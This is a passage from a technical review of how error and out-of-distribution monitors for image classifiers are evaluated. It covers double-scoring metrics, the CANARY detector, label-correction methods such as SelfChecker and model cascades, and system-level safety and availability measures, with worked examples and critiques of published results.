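All these areas assume that one score decides which predictions to accept. Earlier sections described scores that detect unfamiliar images well and errors badly, or the reverse, so it is natural to use one of each. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, a different group from the Li, Lu and colleagues who criticised OOD detectors, propose metrics for such a pair. The system accepts an image x only if it passes both tests:

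s(OOD) ≥ t(OOD) and s(ID) ≥ t(ID)

The first score, s(OOD), is high for familiar images, and the second, s(ID), is high when the label is probably right. Each has its own threshold t.

To summarise the result, Li and colleagues count the ID images that the system accepts and labels correctly. Their positives are therefore the predictions worth accepting, not the ones worth rejecting:

precision = correct accepted ID images / all accepted images

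recall = correct accepted ID images / all ID images

DS-F1 (DS for "double scoring") is the highest F1 that any pair of thresholds achieves:

DS-F1 = max over t(OOD), t(ID) of F1

DS-AURC extends the risk-coverage curve. Coverage becomes the share of ID images accepted, so rejecting an unfamiliar image costs nothing. The selective risk counts every accepted OOD image as an error:

risk = (wrong accepted ID images + accepted OOD images) / all accepted images

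Many pairs of thresholds can give the same coverage u. DS-AURC takes the pair with the lowest risk at each coverage and averages:

DS-AURC = ∫ from 0 to 1 of [lowest risk at coverage u] du

A pair of scores can never do worse on these metrics than either score alone, because the search includes thresholds so low that one test accepts everything and acceptance depends only on the other score. The finding that double scoring "consistently outperforms single scoring" is therefore partly true by construction, and the size of the improvement is the more interesting result.

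The next table gives DS-AURC (times 1,000) on the OpenOOD datasets. The first score is either softmax confidence or one of two OOD scores, and the second is always softmax confidence. Using softmax confidence for both amounts to using it alone.

| Familiar images and network | Unfamiliar images | Softmax alone | With Mahalanobis | With ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | Near-OOD | 202.4 | 201.8 | 199.6 |
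| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | Far-OOD | 367.6 | 355.1 | 331.4 |
| ImageNet, DeiT-B | Near-OOD | 241.4 | 226.2 | 239.3 |
| ImageNet, DeiT-B | Far-OOD | 98.1 | 77.3 | 93.4 |
| ImageNet, DINOv3 | Near-OOD | 168.3 | 154.6 | 146.4 |
| ImageNet, DINOv3 | Far-OOD | 48.1 | 40.4 | 39.3 |

On far-OOD images, the better of the two pairs cuts the risk by 10% to 21%. On near-OOD images, it cuts the risk by about 1% for CIFAR-100 and 6% for DeiT-B, a vision transformer. Li and colleagues call the near-OOD gains marginal. That fits those networks, but the reduction is 13% with the much stronger DINOv3, possibly because the OOD scores need better features.

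DS-F1 changes less. On CIFAR-100, adding ReAct raised it from 57.0 to 58.4 on far-OOD images and by 0.01 on near-OOD images. With DINOv3, it rose from 75.4 to 76.8 on near-OOD images and from 84.4 to 85.3 on far-OOD images.

An OOD score can help softmax confidence but, at least in one CIFAR-100 experiment, couldn't replace it. When Li and colleagues used ViM, a good OOD detector, for both scores, DS-F1 on near-OOD images fell from 67 to 47.

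Better training can lower DS-AURC more than adding a second score does. Li and colleagues also developed a training recipe, SURE+, which raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 77.3% to 81.7%. It lowered the near-OOD DS-AURC from 202 to 173 with softmax confidence alone, while the best second score on the original network lowered it only to 196. A developer who looked only at DS-AURC could easily credit the monitor with an improvement that came from the classifier.

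#### Counting every accepted OOD image as an error

This rule is right for novel classes, and the OOD sets in the table contain only those, apart from any undetected overlaps. But it overcounts errors on shifted images of known classes. If the 200 shifted images in the invented example counted as OOD, the 48 that the monitor accepts and the classifier labels correctly would become errors. The selective risk would rise from 7.6% to 108/792, or 13.6%, even though the classifier mislabeled no additional images. An evaluator who adds foggy or blurred images to such a test should check the classifier's label for each one, as in OMS detection.

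#### Choosing the thresholds on the evaluation data

DS-F1 uses the pair of thresholds that works best on the images it scores, which a developer could find only by already knowing the answers for those images. DS-AURC has the same problem at every coverage. To measure how much this matters for F1, Li and colleagues chose thresholds on CIFAR-100 validation images mixed with CIFAR-10 photographs, then tested them on other CIFAR-100 images mixed with handwritten digits.

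| Score | F1 with thresholds from the validation images | F1 with the best thresholds for the test images |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 24.4 | 27.2 |
| ReAct | 24.9 | 30.3 |
| Both | 26.0 | 31.9 |

With realistic thresholds, using both scores still improves on ReAct alone by 1.1 points. But knowing the best thresholds adds 5.9 points, over five times as much. DS-F1 is an upper limit on what the pair of scores could achieve, and a deployed system is likely to score lower.

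### CANARY: two scores merged into one

A developer can also combine two scores into one and keep a single threshold. Shin and Kim do this in CANARY, the error detector discussed earlier in the comparison of corruptions with natural shifts.

The work is motivated by a limitation of softmax confidence, which can stay high even when an image's activations are unusual for the predicted class. In ViT-B/16, the vision transformer used most in the experiments, the last layer before the logits has 768 activations, and softmax confidence reduces them to one number. At any given point, a small change in the activations affects the confidence only to the extent that it follows one particular direction. Small changes in the 767 directions perpendicular to it have almost no effect.

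Those other directions may not contain anything useful. Shin and Kim found that much of what distance-based detectors measure is how clearly an image belongs to one class and not another, which softmax confidence already reflects. Comparing an image with its predicted class, instead of with all classes, raised the AUROC of a distance score by 5.6 percentage points when they used the score alone, but by only about 0.2 points when they combined it with softmax confidence.

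CANARY tries to keep only the part that confidence lacks:

1. It takes the activations of correctly classified training images, finds the 512 directions in which they vary most, and removes them. The remainder is the residual, which has 256 dimensions for ViT-B/16.
2. For a new image, it measures the distance from the image's residual to the 100th nearest one among training images of the predicted class.
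3. It converts both signals to percentiles, using correctly classified validation images. The residual score s(r) is the share of those images with a larger distance, and s(m) is the share with a lower softmax confidence.
4. It combines the two with a weight w, and a low result marks a suspicious prediction:

S = w × ln s(m) + (1 − w) × ln s(r)

Suppose w is 0.8. An image with s(m) = 0.6 and s(r) = 0.02 gets S = −1.19, because the classifier is fairly confident but the residual is very unusual. A second image with s(m) = 0.4 and s(r) = 0.5 gets S = −0.87. Softmax confidence would reject the second image before the first, whereas CANARY would do the reverse.

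Shin and Kim tested five networks under 77 conditions each: the 75 ImageNet-C corruptions, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R. CANARY did at least as well as softmax confidence, measured by excess AURC, in 382 of the 385 cases. The averages over the 77 conditions are more informative than this count.

| Network | Weight w on confidence | Excess AURC × 1,000, softmax | Excess AURC × 1,000, CANARY | AUROC, softmax | AUROC, CANARY |
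|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.95 | 58.2 | 57.8 | 85.4% | 85.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.95 | 82.3 | 81.3 | 83.9% | 84.0% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.80 | 61.4 | 56.9 | 85.3% | 85.8% |
| Swin-B | 0.80 | 74.2 | 66.6 | 83.0% | 83.8% |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.70 | 87.5 | 78.0 | 83.2% | 84.1% |

The AUROC never rises by as much as one percentage point. The gain is easiest to interpret in terms of AUGRC. For EfficientNet-B4, AUGRC falls from 155.3 to 153.3 (both multiplied by 1,000), so the monitor accepts two fewer errors per thousand predictions, averaged over all thresholds. For ViT-B/16, the reduction is 0.2 per thousand, or one error in 5,000 predictions.

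The count of 382 is weaker evidence than it appears. With a weight of 0.95, CANARY ranks predictions almost as softmax confidence does, so it has little room to do worse. The conditions are also far from independent, because 375 of the 385 are corrupted versions of the same photographs. Still, a monitor that almost never makes results worse is worth having when it needs so little computation and storage. Shin and Kim measured an extra 50 microseconds per image on a desktop graphics card, and the stored residuals for ViT-B/16 take about 0.6 gigabytes.

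CANARY helps most where softmax confidence ranks errors badly, and the quality of that ranking can vary even between models with the same design. Shin and Kim compared two versions of ViT-B/16 that differ only in their final stage of training. The version with slightly higher accuracy (85.1% against 84.5%) had the worse confidence ranking, and CANARY raised its AUROC by 0.42 points, compared with 0.08 for the other version. A developer can check the confidence ranking on ordinary validation images beforehand to get a rough idea of whether CANARY will help.

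The largest gains came on ImageNet-R, the collection of paintings and cartoons, where the excess AURC for EfficientNet-B4 fell from 140.4 to 108.9. But another detector, fDBD, which uses the distance from the activations to the boundaries between classes, beat CANARY on those images with all five networks. On noisy photographs, fDBD was worse than plain softmax confidence. CANARY was the best of 20 detectors in 308 of the 385 cases, but that total would mislead a developer who mostly expects drawings.

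CANARY also can't catch an error if the activations look typical of the wrong class, because the residual is then normal too. Shin and Kim suggest adding a signal that doesn't come from these activations, such as a check of the raw image.

### When the baseline is suspiciously weak

Errors in computing the baseline can easily be larger than gains of this size. FD-Shifts found such an error in softmax confidence. If the top logit of a ten-class network exceeds all the others by 20, the softmax probability is so close to 1 that 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1. A lead of 30 gives the same result, so the monitor can no longer tell which of the two predictions was more confident.

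This rounding affected 82% of a vision transformer's predictions on CIFAR-10. The AUROC for detecting errors was 85.9% in 32-bit arithmetic and 94.9% in 64-bit, a difference ten times as large as CANARY's best average gain. A new detector may therefore beat a 32-bit baseline only because it avoids the rounding. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* recommends converting the logits to 64-bit numbers, or dividing them by a constant, before applying softmax.

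*Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (Arunan J, 2026) is a more extreme case. It describes an error detector that analyses how activations change from layer to layer. On CIFAR-10, the detector had an average AUROC of 79.0%, compared with 50.5% for softmax confidence. A softmax baseline at chance level is hard to believe, because FD-Shifts measured about 94% for softmax confidence on the same dataset with a classifier of nearly the same accuracy. The new detector's average is also well below that figure. The most likely explanation is a fault in the experimental setup.

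The average also combines three very different training runs, which scored 90.9%, 50.0% and 96.2%. One of the three detectors learned nothing. Arunan J trained on failures from the same validation set used for the reported results, so even the two good scores may be too high. The proposed warning sign, a jump in the frequency content of the activations between layers, was only 1.9% larger for errors than for correct predictions. If both groups follow bell curves, a difference that small relative to their spread would give an AUROC of about 55% on its own. Removing the frequency features raised the first run's score from 90.9% to 95.8%.

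## Correcting a wrong label instead of rejecting it

All the measures so far concern which predictions a monitor rejects. A working system also has to respond to a rejection. Engineers call this response recovery, a term that covers three different actions.

| Recovery | What the system does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding | Discards the label and puts nothing in its place | The car ignores the sign |
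| Fallback | Hands the case to a person, a larger network or a safe routine | The driver takes over, or the car stops |
| Correction | Replaces the label with another one | "No entry" becomes "stop" |

Most monitor benchmarks measure only how well a monitor withholds wrong predictions. In the 2021 benchmark, for example, a rejection cancels the classifier's output. Carvalho (2023), in *Safety Monitoring for Machine Learning in Critical Applications*, also chose withholding, which engineers call fail-silent behaviour because the system gives either an answer that is probably right or no answer. Ferreira and colleagues note in their 2025 survey that most studies cover only raising a flag, not more complex reactions.

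The survey also describes indirect repairs. The system can remove haze or water drops from the image and run the classifier again, or switch to a backup sensor. If the classifier's output doesn't clearly favor "car" or "truck", the system could use the label "vehicle", which is less informative but more likely to be right.

### No known label fits a novel class

When a classifier of cats and dogs receives a picture of a frog, a corrector that chooses among the same labels can only replace one error with another. Ferreira and colleagues therefore advise against trying to recover from novel classes by finding a better label. If 60% of the errors that a monitor catches in a test come from novel classes, even a perfect corrector can fix only the other 40%.

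A corrector can avoid the problem if it has an extra answer for unfamiliar images. Lebedev, Kazantsev and Stasenko (2025) define such a system in *Error correction in multiclass image classification of facial emotion on unbalanced samples*. It keeps the classifier's label for familiar images and otherwise answers "new class". That answer is correct for a frog, but for most purposes it amounts to rejecting the image and giving a reason.

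Their experiment tested an easier task, adding a class that the developer already knew about. They trained a network on photographs of faces showing six of seven emotions, then trained a corrector on the network's internal values for other photographs covering all seven, including labelled examples of the missing emotion. The corrector recovered 81% of the happy faces when happiness was the missing class, but only 20% of the angry faces when anger was missing. The happiness corrector also mislabelled 12% of the sad faces that the network had labelled correctly. Retraining the network on all seven emotions gave better results but took more computation.

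### Counting fixed and broken labels

A corrector can turn an error into a correct label, turn a correct label into an error, or exchange one error for another. A fair test counts all three. Lebedev and colleagues define two rates for the first two outcomes, which they compute separately for each class:

Gain = errors fixed / all of the classifier's errors

Harm = correct labels broken / all of the classifier's correct labels

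Computed over all images instead, they give the change in accuracy. If the classifier's accuracy is a, then

accuracy after correction = a + (1 − a) × Gain − a × Harm

Correction raises accuracy only if Gain is more than a/(1 − a) times Harm, where a is the classifier's accuracy. This ratio rises with a, so more accurate classifiers are harder to improve by correction. For a classifier that is right 95% of the time, Gain must be more than 19 times Harm, so a corrector that breaks 1% of the correct labels must fix more than 19% of the errors to raise accuracy.

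In the invented example with 1,000 images, the monitor rejected 208 labels, of which 100 were wrong and 108 were right. Suppose a corrector chooses a label for each of those images and may keep the original. The table compares two correctors that differ only in how many correct labels they replace with wrong ones.

| | Corrector E | Corrector F |
|---|---|---|
| Errors fixed | 45 | 45 |
| Errors still wrong | 55 | 55 |
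| Correct labels kept | 80 | 48 |
| Correct labels broken | 28 | 60 |
| Accuracy on all 1,000 images (84.0% before) | 85.7% | 82.5% |

A report that mentioned only the 45 fixed errors would make the two correctors look equally good.

Even corrector E's improvement could be luck. If a corrector were as likely to break a label as to fix one, 73 changes would include 36.5 fixes on average, with a standard deviation of about 4.3. Corrector E's 45 fixes are two standard deviations above that average, so a test with 1,000 images is barely large enough to show that this corrector helps.

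The 55 remaining errors also need checking, because the corrector may have replaced a wrong label with a more dangerous one. If the classifier labels a stop sign "give way" and the corrector changes this to "priority road", accuracy stays the same but the car no longer slows down.

### How SelfChecker finds another label

SelfChecker, from Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*, raises alarms and also proposes a replacement label, which the paper calls advice. It builds on the finding that a network sometimes reaches the right answer in an intermediate layer and then loses it in the last one. It works as follows:

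1. For each class and each layer, SelfChecker collects the activations of the training images of that class and estimates their density. The method, kernel density estimation, places a small bell curve on every training point and averages the curves, so the density is high where many training images lie.
2. For a new image, it computes these densities in each layer. The class with the highest density is that layer's inferred class.
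3. Some layers are misleading, so SelfChecker tries every combination of layers on separate validation images. For each label that the classifier can give, it keeps the combination with the best F1 for detecting errors. A network with 16 layers has 65,535 combinations.
4. If most of the selected layers disagree with the classifier's label, SelfChecker raises a provisional alarm.
5. Other combinations of layers, selected for how well they identify the true class, then vote on a replacement. The votes carry weights based on which mix-ups occurred in the validation images. A classifier may often confuse a 1 with a 7, for example, but rarely with a 2.
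6. If the winning class is the classifier's own label, SelfChecker cancels the alarm. Otherwise the alarm stands and the winning class becomes the advice. The same vote can also raise an alarm that step 4 missed.

In the paper's example, a network labels a handwritten 6 as "1". The classes inferred from its three convolutional layers are 1, 6 and 6, so a majority vote among them would raise an alarm and give the right answer, 6.

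Step 6 removes many false alarms. With a ResNet-20 on photographs of clothing, it cut them from 323 to 91, while the number of justified alarms fell only from 402 to 376. But the step also makes the advice always differ from the classifier's label, so a system that always follows the advice replaces a correct label with a wrong one at every false alarm.

#### Good alarms, weak advice

Xiao and colleagues tested SelfChecker on images of handwritten digits and clothing, and on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using up to three networks for each. On average it flagged 60.56% of the wrong predictions and 2.04% of the correct ones. ConfidNet, the error detector discussed earlier, flagged 54.30% of the wrong predictions and had more false alarms.

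The advice had much less effect. It raised accuracy by an average of 0.138 percentage points on the datasets with ten classes and lowered it by 0.65 points on CIFAR-100. Xiao and colleagues attribute the loss to CIFAR-100 having far more labels and only 100 validation images per class for selecting layers. In their experience, the advice helps when there are more than 200 validation images per class.

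The published rates are enough to estimate how many wrong labels were fixed and how many correct ones were made wrong. The false alarms give the number made wrong, and the change in accuracy then gives the number fixed. The table shows these estimates for 10,000 test images, assuming that the system follows all advice. Its last column shows what the accuracy among accepted predictions would have been if the system had instead withheld every flagged label.

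| Dataset and network | Errors flagged | Errors fixed | Correct labels broken | Accuracy before | Accuracy with advice | Accuracy if withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, VGG-16 | 84 | 65 | 31 | 98.9% | 99.2% | 99.7% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 386 | 131 | 107 | 92.2% | 92.4% | 95.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ConvNet | 1,210 | 182 | 164 | 80.5% | 80.6% | 91.4% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 2,797 | 376 | 439 | 66.8% | 66.2% | 92.3% |

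On the digits, SelfChecker fixed about three quarters of the errors it flagged. On CIFAR-100, it detected errors well but fixed only about one in seven of those it flagged, replacing most of the others with different wrong labels. Withholding the flagged labels instead would have raised accuracy from 67% to 92%, but the system would then have labeled only 68% of the images.

SelfChecker also assumes that images in deployment resemble those used for training and validation. Slight random noise had little effect in a preliminary test, but larger changes made a difference. In a later paper, mostly the same researchers altered images until the classifier mislabelled them and mixed them with ordinary ones. SelfChecker raised average accuracy on this mixture only from 50% to 54%.

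It is slow as well. A check took 35 milliseconds on average, slightly too long for a camera that records 30 frames per second.

### Borrowing the label of a similar training image

*Generalizing Neural Networks by Reflecting Deviating Data in Production* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2021) introduced InputReflector, a tool designed for altered images. The tool is based on the idea that a network may misclassify a blurred image of a dress but correctly classify a similar, sharp one from the training set.

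InputReflector uses two extra networks, both built on the classifier's feature layers. The first measures how far a new image is from the nearest training image, and two limits divide this distance into short, medium and long. The system keeps the classifier's label if the distance is short and raises an alarm without giving a label if it is long. If the distance is medium, the second network, trained to place images of the same class close together, finds the most similar training image, and the system uses that image's label. In one example, the classifier labels a brightened 7 as a 1, but the most similar training image is a 7, so the system changes the label to 7.

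The developers trained the first network on ordinary, blurred and very blurred images, then tested the system on images with changed brightness, contrast and zoom as well as blur. It recognised 77.19% of the altered images and fixed 77.50% of those. Average accuracy on a mixture of ordinary and altered images rose from 50.08% to 84.63%.

This test is very favourable to a corrector. Xiao and colleagues altered each image just enough for the classifier to start getting it wrong, so the corrector had hardly any correct labels to break. In real use, a classifier is right about many blurred photographs, as the CIFAR-10 brightness experiment showed for brightened ones, and a wrong match could replace a correct label with a wrong one. A related test on ordinary images is more reassuring, because accuracy did not fall with any of the networks.

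A simpler method, retraining the classifier with blurred images added to its training set, worked about as well. It gave an average accuracy of 84.02% and needed no corrector at run time. InputReflector had a clearer advantage when the added images included adversarial attacks. Retraining on those images lowered a ResNet-20's accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs from 81.6% to 75.4%, while accuracy with InputReflector was 83.0%.

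The long-distance alarm is meant to prevent images of novel classes from being relabelled, but it separated other datasets and unrecognisably altered images from the rest with an average AUROC of only 80.5%. Some novel images will therefore fall in the middle range and receive the label of a training image that merely looks similar.

### Correcting only the dangerous errors

In *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction*, Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates (2026) try to correct only severe errors. In their skin lesion experiment, an error is severe if the classifier confuses a benign lesion with a malignant one, and mild if it confuses two benign types or two malignant types.

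The system adds two small models, both built from decision trees, which use only the classifier's list of probabilities. The first predicts whether the label is wrong. If so, the second predicts whether the error is severe. If it predicts a severe error, the system switches to the opposite group and chooses the most probable class there, so "melanoma" might become the most probable benign type. Otherwise, the system keeps the original label.

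On 1,512 test images, the number of correct diagnoses rose from 1,198 to 1,262 and severe errors fell from 220 to 145, which the paper describes as a 34.1% reduction in dangerous errors. Its breakdown of the errors is less encouraging.

| Error | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Benign lesion labelled malignant | 153 | 75 |
| Benign lesion given the wrong benign type | 64 | 78 |
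| Malignant lesion labelled benign | 67 | 70 |
| Malignant lesion given the wrong malignant type | 30 | 27 |
| All errors | 314 | 250 |

All of the improvement came from benign lesions. The classifier made 97 errors on malignant lesions both before and after correction, but three more of these lesions were labelled benign afterwards, which is the error most likely to lead to a death. Correction also avoided 78 false cancer warnings, so it is worthwhile only if a missed cancer is less than 26 times as bad as a false warning, and many doctors would put the ratio higher.

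On prostate tissue, the same method did reduce the number of cancerous samples labelled healthy, from 136 to 115. So it doesn't always favour the harmless kind of error, but the total number of severe errors doesn't show when it does. These totals are also net changes, so they don't show how many correct diagnoses the system changed to wrong ones.

Part of the accuracy gain on skin lesions did not require a corrector. A network of the same design trained only to separate benign from malignant lesions was 89.4% accurate at that task, compared with 85.5% for the original classifier and 90.4% for the corrected one.

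### Rules that erase a label before replacing it

A corrector can also use knowledge about which labels are compatible. *Probabilistic Foundations for Metacognition via Hybrid-AI* (2025) describes systems that use detection rules and correction rules. A detection rule marks a certain label as an error when some other condition also holds. In one example, the label "Toyota" is an error if the condition "US" applies to the same object. A correction rule assigns a new label, but only to an object whose label a detection rule has already erased. A cautious set of detection rules therefore limits how many correct labels the system can wrongly change.

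Detection rules can be learned from a model's past failures, so experts don't have to write them by hand. Kricheli, Vo and colleagues (2024) did this in *Error Detection and Constraint Recovery in Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification without Prior Knowledge* and tested the rules on datasets that included pictures of military vehicles. The rules can also reveal which labels exclude each other. But a contradiction between two predictions proves only that at least one is wrong. If a system labels an object both "Toyota" and "US", the mistake may be "US", and erasing "Toyota" would then remove a correct label.

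*Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (2026) reports a related result on synthetic images. Each rule combines eight simpler concepts. Separate classifiers detect these concepts in the image, and the best-matching rule implies a label. For three ResNets, the concept predictions had a mean accuracy of only 74% to 87%, yet together they sometimes implied the right label when the network's own was wrong. For nine networks that were at least 90% accurate, the rules' labels were about as accurate as the networks' own, so replacing every label would have changed overall accuracy very little.

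### Handing the image to a larger network

A fallback network can correct a label too, because it classifies the image again. Developers often use this arrangement, a cascade, to save computation. A small network handles every image, and a larger one handles only those on which the small one is unsure. *Calibration-Aware Uncertainty Cascades for Efficient Heterogeneous Model Collaboration* (2026) gives the average cost per image as

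average cost = cost of the small network + ρ × cost of the large network

where ρ is the share of images passed on. The system can return the large network's label or combine the outputs of both.

Weiss and Tonella (2023), in *Adopting Two Supervisors for Efficient Use of Large-Scale Remote Deep Neural Networks*, add a second monitor after the large network. In their example, a wildlife camera's small network might label a deer in fog "beaver" with low confidence, so the camera sends the picture to a larger network on a remote server, which recognises the deer. If mud covers the lens, both networks have low confidence, and the park's staff receive a warning instead of a label. Because the design can withhold a label as well as correct one, it can also handle novel classes. They object to studies that score a justified refusal as a correct answer, because a refused answer is "certainly not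 equivalent to a correct one".

On ordinary images, cascades correct far more errors than the other methods described here. In *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations*, Mitra, Kushwaha and Bießmann (2026) paired a small network with a ResNet-18 and sent the ResNet-18 every image that the small network classified with less than 70% confidence.

| Dataset | Small network alone | Cascade | Large network alone |
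|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 75.2% | 92.2% | 94.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 35.7% | 74.4% | 77.1% |

The cascade does so well because the second network is much better than the first. A developer who can run the large network on every image gets slightly higher accuracy without a cascade, but has no better network to correct that network's errors.

The cascade had two weaknesses on corrupted images. With the mildest noise on CIFAR-10, the large network still classified 84% of the images correctly, but the cascade managed only about 58%, because the small network's confidence was no longer a good guide to which of its predictions were wrong. With the strongest noise on CIFAR-100, the large network was also nearly always wrong, so passing images on to it could not help.

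Mitra and colleagues also tested sequences of 30 frames in which the image gradually changed. On CIFAR-10, the share of images passed to the large network fell from about 50% to between 34% and 39%, even though accuracy also fell. The labels changed less often from frame to frame, which could easily be mistaken for reliability. Evaluators should therefore record, for each condition, how often the fallback runs and how often it is right when it does.

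### When rejection is better than an uncertain correction

Correcting labels can be worse than rejecting them, even when it raises overall accuracy. In the invented example, corrector E raised accuracy from 84.0% to 85.7%. It supplied 125 more correct labels and 83 more wrong ones than withholding all 208 labels would have. Of the labels that reached the system, 14.3% were wrong with correction, compared with 7.6% with withholding.

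Which is better depends on the costs. Let W be the cost of acting on a wrong label and R the cost of a rejection, which depends on the mission. If the proposed label has a probability q of being right, and acting on a correct label costs nothing, its expected cost is (1 − q) × W. Correction is better than rejection only if this is less than R, which means

q > 1 − R/W

If a wrong label is ten times as bad as a rejection, a proposed label must be more than 90% likely to be right to be worth using. Corrector E's labels were right 60% of the time, so using all of them makes sense only if a wrong label is less than 2.5 times as bad as a rejection. SelfChecker's advice for the VGG-16 on CIFAR-100 was right in about 12% of cases, by the estimates above, so following it makes sense only if a wrong label is barely worse than a rejection.

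These are averages, and some proposed labels are much more likely to be right than others. A developer can therefore set a separate threshold for corrections and use a proposed label only when its estimated probability of being right exceeds that threshold. The estimate has to be well calibrated on rejected images, which are the hardest to classify, so checking it on the full test set is not enough.

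## What the monitor does to the safety and availability of the system

A rejection or a wrong label has its consequences outside the classifier, in the car or aircraft that acts on the label. In *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022), the same four researchers who argued for scoring monitors on wrong predictions therefore judge a monitor by how it changes the behaviour of the whole system. They measure the hazard that the monitor removes (Safety Gain), the hazard that remains (Residual Hazard), and the useful service that the system loses (Availability Cost).

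### Differences in expected return

At each moment, the system receives a safety reward and a mission reward. The safety reward is very low if, for example, the car has just hit a pedestrian, and the mission reward is for making progress. A prediction's safety return, R(S), is the sum of the safety rewards from just after the prediction until the end of the trip, and its mission return, R(M), is the sum of the mission rewards over the same period.

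The measures compare these returns for three versions of the system: with the classifier f alone, with f and the monitor m, and with an ideal classifier f* that is always right.

Safety Gain = average of [R(S) with f and m − R(S) with f]

Residual Hazard = average of [R(S) with f* − R(S) with f and m]

Availability Cost = average of [R(M) with f − R(M) with f and m]

The averages cover every input that the system could receive in its intended operating conditions, weighted by probability. When Safety Gain and Residual Hazard are added together, the monitor cancels out:

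Safety Gain + Residual Hazard = average of [R(S) with f* − R(S) with f]

This sum is the hazard that the classifier causes on its own, so it must be the same for every monitor tested on the same classifier and images. Readers can check published results by comparing the sum across these monitors.

Nobody can compute the exact averages, because that would require the probability of every input and the future course of every trip. Evaluators instead use a labelled test set and a simple rule that estimates the returns of each decision. For n test images, the Safety Gain becomes

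Safety Gain ≈ (1/n) × sum over the images of [estimated R(S) with f and m − estimated R(S) with f]

and the other two measures change in the same way. The estimate is only as good as the rule and the mix of test images.

### When every error is equally harmful

For classification, the simplest rule gives a safety return of 0 to a wrong label that the monitor accepts and 1 to everything else. The mission return is 0 for a correct label that the monitor rejects and 1 for everything else. If e is the share of predictions that are wrong, the measures reduce to familiar rates:

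Safety Gain = TP/n = recall × e

Residual Hazard = FN/n = false negative rate × e

Availability Cost = FP/n = false positive rate × (1 − e)

In the invented example with 1,000 images, the monitor catches 100 errors, misses 60 and rejects 108 correct predictions. Its Safety Gain is 0.100, its Residual Hazard 0.060 and its Availability Cost 0.108. A monitor that rejected the same number of predictions, 208, at random would have a Safety Gain of about 0.033 and an Availability Cost of about 0.175.

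Under this rule, the Safety Gain can't be negative, and it tends to rise as the monitor rejects more. A monitor that rejects everything has the highest possible Safety Gain, 0.160, and no Residual Hazard, but its Availability Cost is 0.840. The rule also leaves justified rejections out of the Availability Cost. In the example, the car goes without a label 208 times, but only 108 of those count.

### When some errors are worse than others

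A car that mistakes a "speed limit 30" sign for "speed limit 20" loses a little time, but one that mistakes a "stop" sign for "speed limit 30" may cause a crash. Guerin and colleagues use this example to show the simple rule's main weakness, which is that it treats all errors as equally harmful. An evaluator can fix this by assigning each kind of error a harm h between 0 and 1 and setting the safety return of an accepted error to 1 − h. Each error that the monitor catches then adds h/n to the Safety Gain instead of 1/n.

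Suppose 20 of the 160 errors in the invented example are stop signs read as speed limits, each with a harm of 1, and the other 140 are mild, each with a harm of 0.05. Two monitors, G and H, reject the same number of correct labels but catch different errors.

| | Monitor G | Monitor H |
|---|---|---|
| Severe errors caught, out of 20 | 4 | 18 |
| Mild errors caught, out of 140 | 96 | 52 |
| Safety Gain, all errors equal | 0.100 | 0.070 |
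| Residual Hazard, all errors equal | 0.060 | 0.090 |
| Safety Gain, weighted by harm | 0.009 | 0.021 |
| Residual Hazard, weighted by harm | 0.018 | 0.006 |
| Availability Cost | 0.108 | 0.108 |

Monitor H is better than monitor G with these weights, although G would be better if all errors counted equally. The evaluator doesn't need exact weights to choose between them. Monitor G catches 44 more mild errors and 14 fewer severe ones, so H is better whenever a mild error is less than about a third as bad as a severe one.

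The weights should come from a hazard analysis of the system. In an example from the 2025 survey by Ferreira and colleagues, an emergency braking system should stop for a pedestrian but may only need to slow down for a moving vehicle. Stopping for every obstacle would be safe but would make the car much less useful.

In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) scored five monitors of an object detector, a network that locates and names objects in an image. They counted every missed object as an error in one test, but in the other they counted only cars missed in a critical region ahead of the vehicle.

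| Monitor | Safety Gain, all misses | Availability Cost, all misses | Safety Gain, dangerous misses | Residual Hazard, dangerous misses | Availability Cost, dangerous misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.202 | 0.236 | 0.0015 | 0.0023 | 0.431 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.185 | 0.208 | 0.0022 | 0.0035 | 0.391 |
| Decision tree | 0.193 | 0.206 | 0.0011 | 0.0038 | 0.396 |
| Neural network | 0.033 | 0.050 | 0.0048 | 0.0009 | 0.769 |
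| Fuzzy rules | 0.018 | 0.014 | 0 | 0.0050 | 0.032 |

The random monitor had the highest Safety Gain when every miss counted, and the neural network had the highest when only dangerous misses counted. But the neural network achieved this by rejecting 77% of the images. It rejected 8% in the other test, so it had probably been trained separately for each target.

The monitor based on fuzzy rules, which Salvi and colleagues propose, has a Safety Gain of zero, meaning that it prevented none of the dangerous misses. Its Availability Cost is low because it rarely rejects anything. Salvi and colleagues nevertheless conclude that it can make the system safer without reducing availability. Safety Gain plus Residual Hazard should also be the same for every monitor, but it ranges from 0.40 to 0.47 when all misses are counted, so small differences between the monitors may mean nothing.

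Developers can also train a monitor specifically on the dangerous errors. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) trained one to recognise images in which an object detector had missed at least one person. The monitor compares the object detector's activations with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision network, and rejects the image if the two don't match. The object detector found 64.3% of the people across all ordinary test images, and 84.5% of those in the images the monitor accepted when its threshold was set for a 5% false alarm rate. When three OOD detectors that used the same activations served as the monitor instead, the object detector found only 65.1% to 65.5% of the people in the accepted images.

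The comparison favours the new monitor, because Zimmermann and colleagues trained it on labelled misses and gave the three OOD detectors only images without misses. The monitor also improved results much less under unfamiliar conditions. Across sketches, paintings, bad weather and three other kinds of unusual image, it raised the average from 29.1% to 34.2%, so the detector still missed most of the people in the images that the monitor accepted.

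### Three experiments, each scored in two ways

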